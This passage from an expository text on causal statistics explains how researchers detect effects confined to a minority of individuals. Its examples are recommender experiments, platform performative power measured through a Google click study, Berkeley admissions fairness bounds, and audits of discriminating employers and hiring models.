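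Two of the 70 possible assignments of the eight users give a lead of 3.5 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/70 ≈ 0.029. The researcher can conclude that the recommender raises at least one user's opinion.

The next hypothesis is that the recommender raises at most one user's answer. That effect could be any size, so the researcher must consider the case that fits the hypothesis best. Suppose the user who answered 9 would have answered 0 without the recommender. After this change, the four users with the recommender have ranks 1, 5, 7 and 8, counting from the lowest answer, and these add up to 21. A total of 21 or more occurs in 17 of the 70 assignments, so p ≈ 0.24 and a single affected user remains a plausible explanation.

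Larger effects and samples allow stronger conclusions. Caughey and colleagues reanalysed a study of chromosome damage in people exposed to benzene, which matched 20 exposed people with 20 similar unexposed people. They concluded with 90% confidence that exposure harms at least 15 of the 40, and that for at least 9 the effect is 5 or more on the study's scale. Exposure was not randomly assigned, so these figures depend on whether the matching made it as good as random.

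A researcher can make such statements for every number of people and every size of effect at once without correcting for the number of tests. When a few people may have reacted strongly, Caughey and colleagues recommend a statistic that gives more weight to the highest ranks. It counts the sets of, say, five people in which a treated person ranks highest.

An experiment could refute a company's claim that a redesign leaves nobody worse off by comparing the distribution of outcomes with and without the redesign. But this comparison gives only a minimum number of people made worse off and doesn't identify them. It also can't detect harm when some people end up worse off and others better off in a way that leaves the distribution unchanged.

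### The cost of finding a minority

Small minorities are expensive to find. Suppose a recommender moves 2% of users by one standard deviation and leaves everyone else alone, so the mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, an experiment needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/0.02² ≈ 39,000

users in each group. If only 1% of users move, it needs four times as many. If another 2% move the same distance in the opposite direction, the mean doesn't change and no sample is large enough to detect the effect in it.

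If the affected 2% share a recorded trait, a researcher can test them separately. The effect within this group is one standard deviation, so about 16 such users per arm are enough, which means recruiting roughly 800 users per arm overall. A researcher who tests 100 traits at the 5% level should expect about five false positives if none of the traits matters. A standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 1,900 users per arm, still far below the 39,000 needed when all users are tested together. The method fails if nobody has recorded the relevant trait, as may happen when a model learns for itself which users are easy to manipulate.

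Opposite changes in users' opinions can show up in the variance. If 2% of users move up by one standard deviation and 2% move down by the same amount, regardless of where they started, the variance rises by 4%. With normally distributed opinions, about 20,000 users per arm are enough to detect this, fewer than are needed to detect the shift in the mean when users move in only one direction. A change in variance also refutes the claim that the recommender moves everyone by the same amount. But the distribution stays exactly the same if 2% of users move from half a standard deviation above the mean to half a standard deviation below it and another 2% do the reverse.

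A researcher can also switch the recommender on and off several times for the same user, in random order, and estimate that user's own average effect. If each user provides two estimates with unrelated errors, the product of the two is, on average, the square of that user's effect, which is positive whether the user moved up or down. If 2% of users move in each direction, the mean of these products is 0.04, even though the mean effect is zero. This method works only if the effect stays the same and nothing carries over from one period to the next, which is plausible for clicks on search results but doubtful for political opinions.

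### How far can a platform steer its users?

Averaging the size of each person's change is also the idea behind *performative power*, a measure of how far a firm can steer its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = max_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the behaviour of user u now, z_f(u) is what that user's behaviour would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" is a chosen measure of distance. The maximum runs over all actions the firm could take. The swap among four users would contribute ½ to the comparison, although its average effect is zero.

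No ordinary experiment can measure P directly, because the distance compares two potential outcomes of the same user. But when outcomes are numbers, the average effect provides a lower limit:

|mean of the individual effects| ≤ mean of their sizes ≤ P.

A small average effect doesn't show that a firm has little power, because effects on different users can offset each other. If one user changes by +3 and another by −1, the average effect is 1, but the average size of the effects is 2. The firm may also have more powerful actions than the one tested.

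Hardt and colleagues apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first increased its clicks by 0.0048 per showing, about 21% of the click rate in the second slot. To treat this as a lower limit on the firm's power, they assume that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. Otherwise, changing the order for everyone at once might have a different effect.

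Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of predicting them as they are, under some conditions on how the firm measures its losses. But performative power doesn't measure harm, because a platform that leads people to better information could have the same performative power as one that misleads them.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower limit without help from any search company. They were interested in a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. They wrote a browser extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds while rearranging it at random. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning. Almost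 all the clicks were on Google.

When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to the result Google had ranked first fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third results reduced that share by 27 percentage points. On searches with a shopping box, adverts, the box and a drop of one place together reduced clicks on the top result by 66%.

The unit here is a search. The fall in the click rate from 43% to 24% means that the swap changed whether people clicked the result in at least 19% of searches. Even with unlimited data, the experiment could not rule out a share as high as 67%, which would require that nobody would have clicked the result in both positions. The lower end seems more realistic, since few people are likely to click a result only because it has moved down.

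Each participant made about 540 recorded clicks, so the same design could estimate each person's average effect across their searches. This works only if rearranging a page doesn't change how people behave in later searches. The researchers kept the changes small partly for this reason, and early users gave no sign of noticing them.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates what such figures might mean for a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while it is one of the top two results, and it would lose 0.8 × 66% of those visits if Google moved it down. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

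### Testing admissions records

Tests of fairness face the same asymmetry, especially when researchers have only records. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. A well-known analysis found no such pattern within departments. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. The researchers concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated.

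Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, allow for something that analysis left out, a hidden factor that influences both where people apply and whether they get in. Technical skill is one possibility. They consider three definitions of fairness:

- The causal graph has no arrow from sex to the decision.
- No applicant's result in any department would change if their sex were different.
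- The admission rate in each department would be the same if everyone were male as if everyone were female.

The third is an average criterion and is weaker than the other two. Yet all three imply exactly the same condition on the records. For every department d,

max_s P(applied to d, admitted | s) + max_s P(applied to d, refused | s) ≤ 1,

where s is the applicant's sex.

Suppose sex makes no difference to any decision, so each applicant has a fixed result in department d. Of all men, the share who apply there and get in can't exceed the share of all applicants the department would admit. Of all women, the share who apply there and are turned away can't exceed the share of all applicants it would refuse. These limits add up to 1, so the two observed shares can't total more than 1. The argument assumes that nothing hidden influences both an applicant's sex and their result.

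Bhadane and colleagues tested the condition on Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the records, and none violated the condition. A violation would have refuted fairness under all three definitions, but finding none doesn't confirm fairness under any of them, so Bhadane and colleagues call fairness at Berkeley "undecidable".

The condition is also hard to violate. Suppose a department receives 30% of the men and 30% of the women, and admits every man and no women. The sum is 0.6, so the department meets the condition despite blatant discrimination. The condition can fail only if a department receives at least half the applicants of one sex, and none of the six did. The million draws therefore provide almost no evidence about how Berkeley treated its applicants.

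Even without a hidden factor, equal admission rates within each department would not show that sex made no difference. One of Bhadane and colleagues' examples works like the reversed lottery for school places. They also warn that opposite biases in two departments can cancel out when averaged.

### Testing one employer at a time

Experimenters can test for discrimination by sending employers made-up applications with randomly chosen names. These studies usually report whether employers discriminate on average. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) presents a method for identifying the particular employers who discriminate.

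They say that a job discriminates if its probability of calling back an applicant depends on race. This criterion is an average over the applications each job might receive. They point out that a court usually wants to know whether one particular plaintiff would have been treated differently, while a regulator looks for a systematic pattern.

Suppose an employer receives two applications with typically white names and two with typically Black names, and calls back only the two white applicants. If race made no difference, each of the six possible pairs of applicants would be equally likely to get the calls, so the probability of this result is 1/6. This is Fisher's test, and with only four applications it can't provide strong evidence against a single employer.

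Kline and Walters therefore combine it with evidence from other employers. In one famous experiment, they estimate that at most 56% of the jobs that called back two applicants did not discriminate. Among all the jobs with two callbacks, 34% had called only the two white applicants. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a job does not discriminate is at most

(1/6 × 0.56)/0.34 ≈ 0.27.

In a more recent experiment, the corresponding limit was 15%, so at least 85% of these jobs involved discrimination. But a more detailed model of the same experiment put the probability of discrimination at 62%, below that supposed minimum. The estimates for single employers depend on how researchers model the other employers.

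Sending several applications to each employer also shows how much employers differ in how they discriminate. Across three experiments, the standard deviation of the gap in callback rates was about twice the average gap. In the two more recent experiments, most employers hardly discriminated and a few discriminated heavily.

Kline and Walters estimate that 17% of employers in the recent experiment discriminated by race. An investigator who sent ten applications to each job could identify 7–10% of these employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 employers, the investigator would catch 12 to 17 of the 170 who discriminate and wrongly accuse fewer than two of the other 830. Investigating every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would lead to many more accusations, most of them false.

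The method assumes that an employer judges each application separately by a stable rule, which Kline and Walters found to be a good approximation. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) studies whole companies instead of single jobs, using an experiment that sampled 125 vacancies from each firm, in different US counties. Researchers tried to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy, about 84,000 applications in total.

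An auditor can use the same approach on a much larger scale by rerunning a hiring model. The auditor needs about 9,800 runs with each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 0.51 probability of "yes" under one name and a 0.49 probability under another.

The auditor should also check for gaps that cancel out when averaged across applications, as in the start-up's hiring rule, which favours younger men and older women. To find them, the auditor can run each application twice under each name, using fresh random draws, and multiply the two differences in outcome between the names. If the gaps are 20 percentage points in either direction, the average product is 0.2² = 0.04 rather than zero, so the auditor can detect the discrimination even if nobody has recorded the applicants' ages.
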